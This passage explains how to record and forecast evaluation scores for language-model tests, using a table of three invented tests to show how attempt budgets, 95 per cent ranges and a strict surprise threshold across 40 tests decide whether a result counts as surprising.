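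The record must include the budget because a forecast applies only to the conditions it assumes. Test C's score was 0.12 with one attempt at each question. With eight attempts, it would be 0.31 under the success rates assumed earlier for its questions. A tester who forecast the one-attempt score but measured the eight-attempt score would get a surprising result caused only by the extra attempts.

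The first four columns of this table show what the record might have looked like for the invented tests, with one attempt, a plain prompt and no tools. The ranges and thresholds use beta distributions with the forecast errors given above. Because the search covers 40 tests, a result counts as a surprise only if the probability of a score at least that high was 0.00125 or less.

| Test | Expected score | 95% range, right answers | Right answers that count as a surprise | Actual result |
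|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 28 to 44 of 50 | 48 | 37 |
| B | 0.31 | 40 to 86 of 200 | 101 | 110 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 to 15 of 200 | 35 | 24 |

Test B counts as a surprise. The score on test C is well outside its 95 per cent range but does not meet the stricter standard, because the forecaster was unsure how high the score might go. Two hundred more questions would hardly help, since the forecast error of 0.02 is much larger than the sampling error of 0.007. The tester would learn more by giving the same questions to other models with similar training. If they all scored between 0 and 0.02, the forecast error would shrink and 24 right answers would be very hard to explain. If several scored around 0.10, the first forecast was too low.
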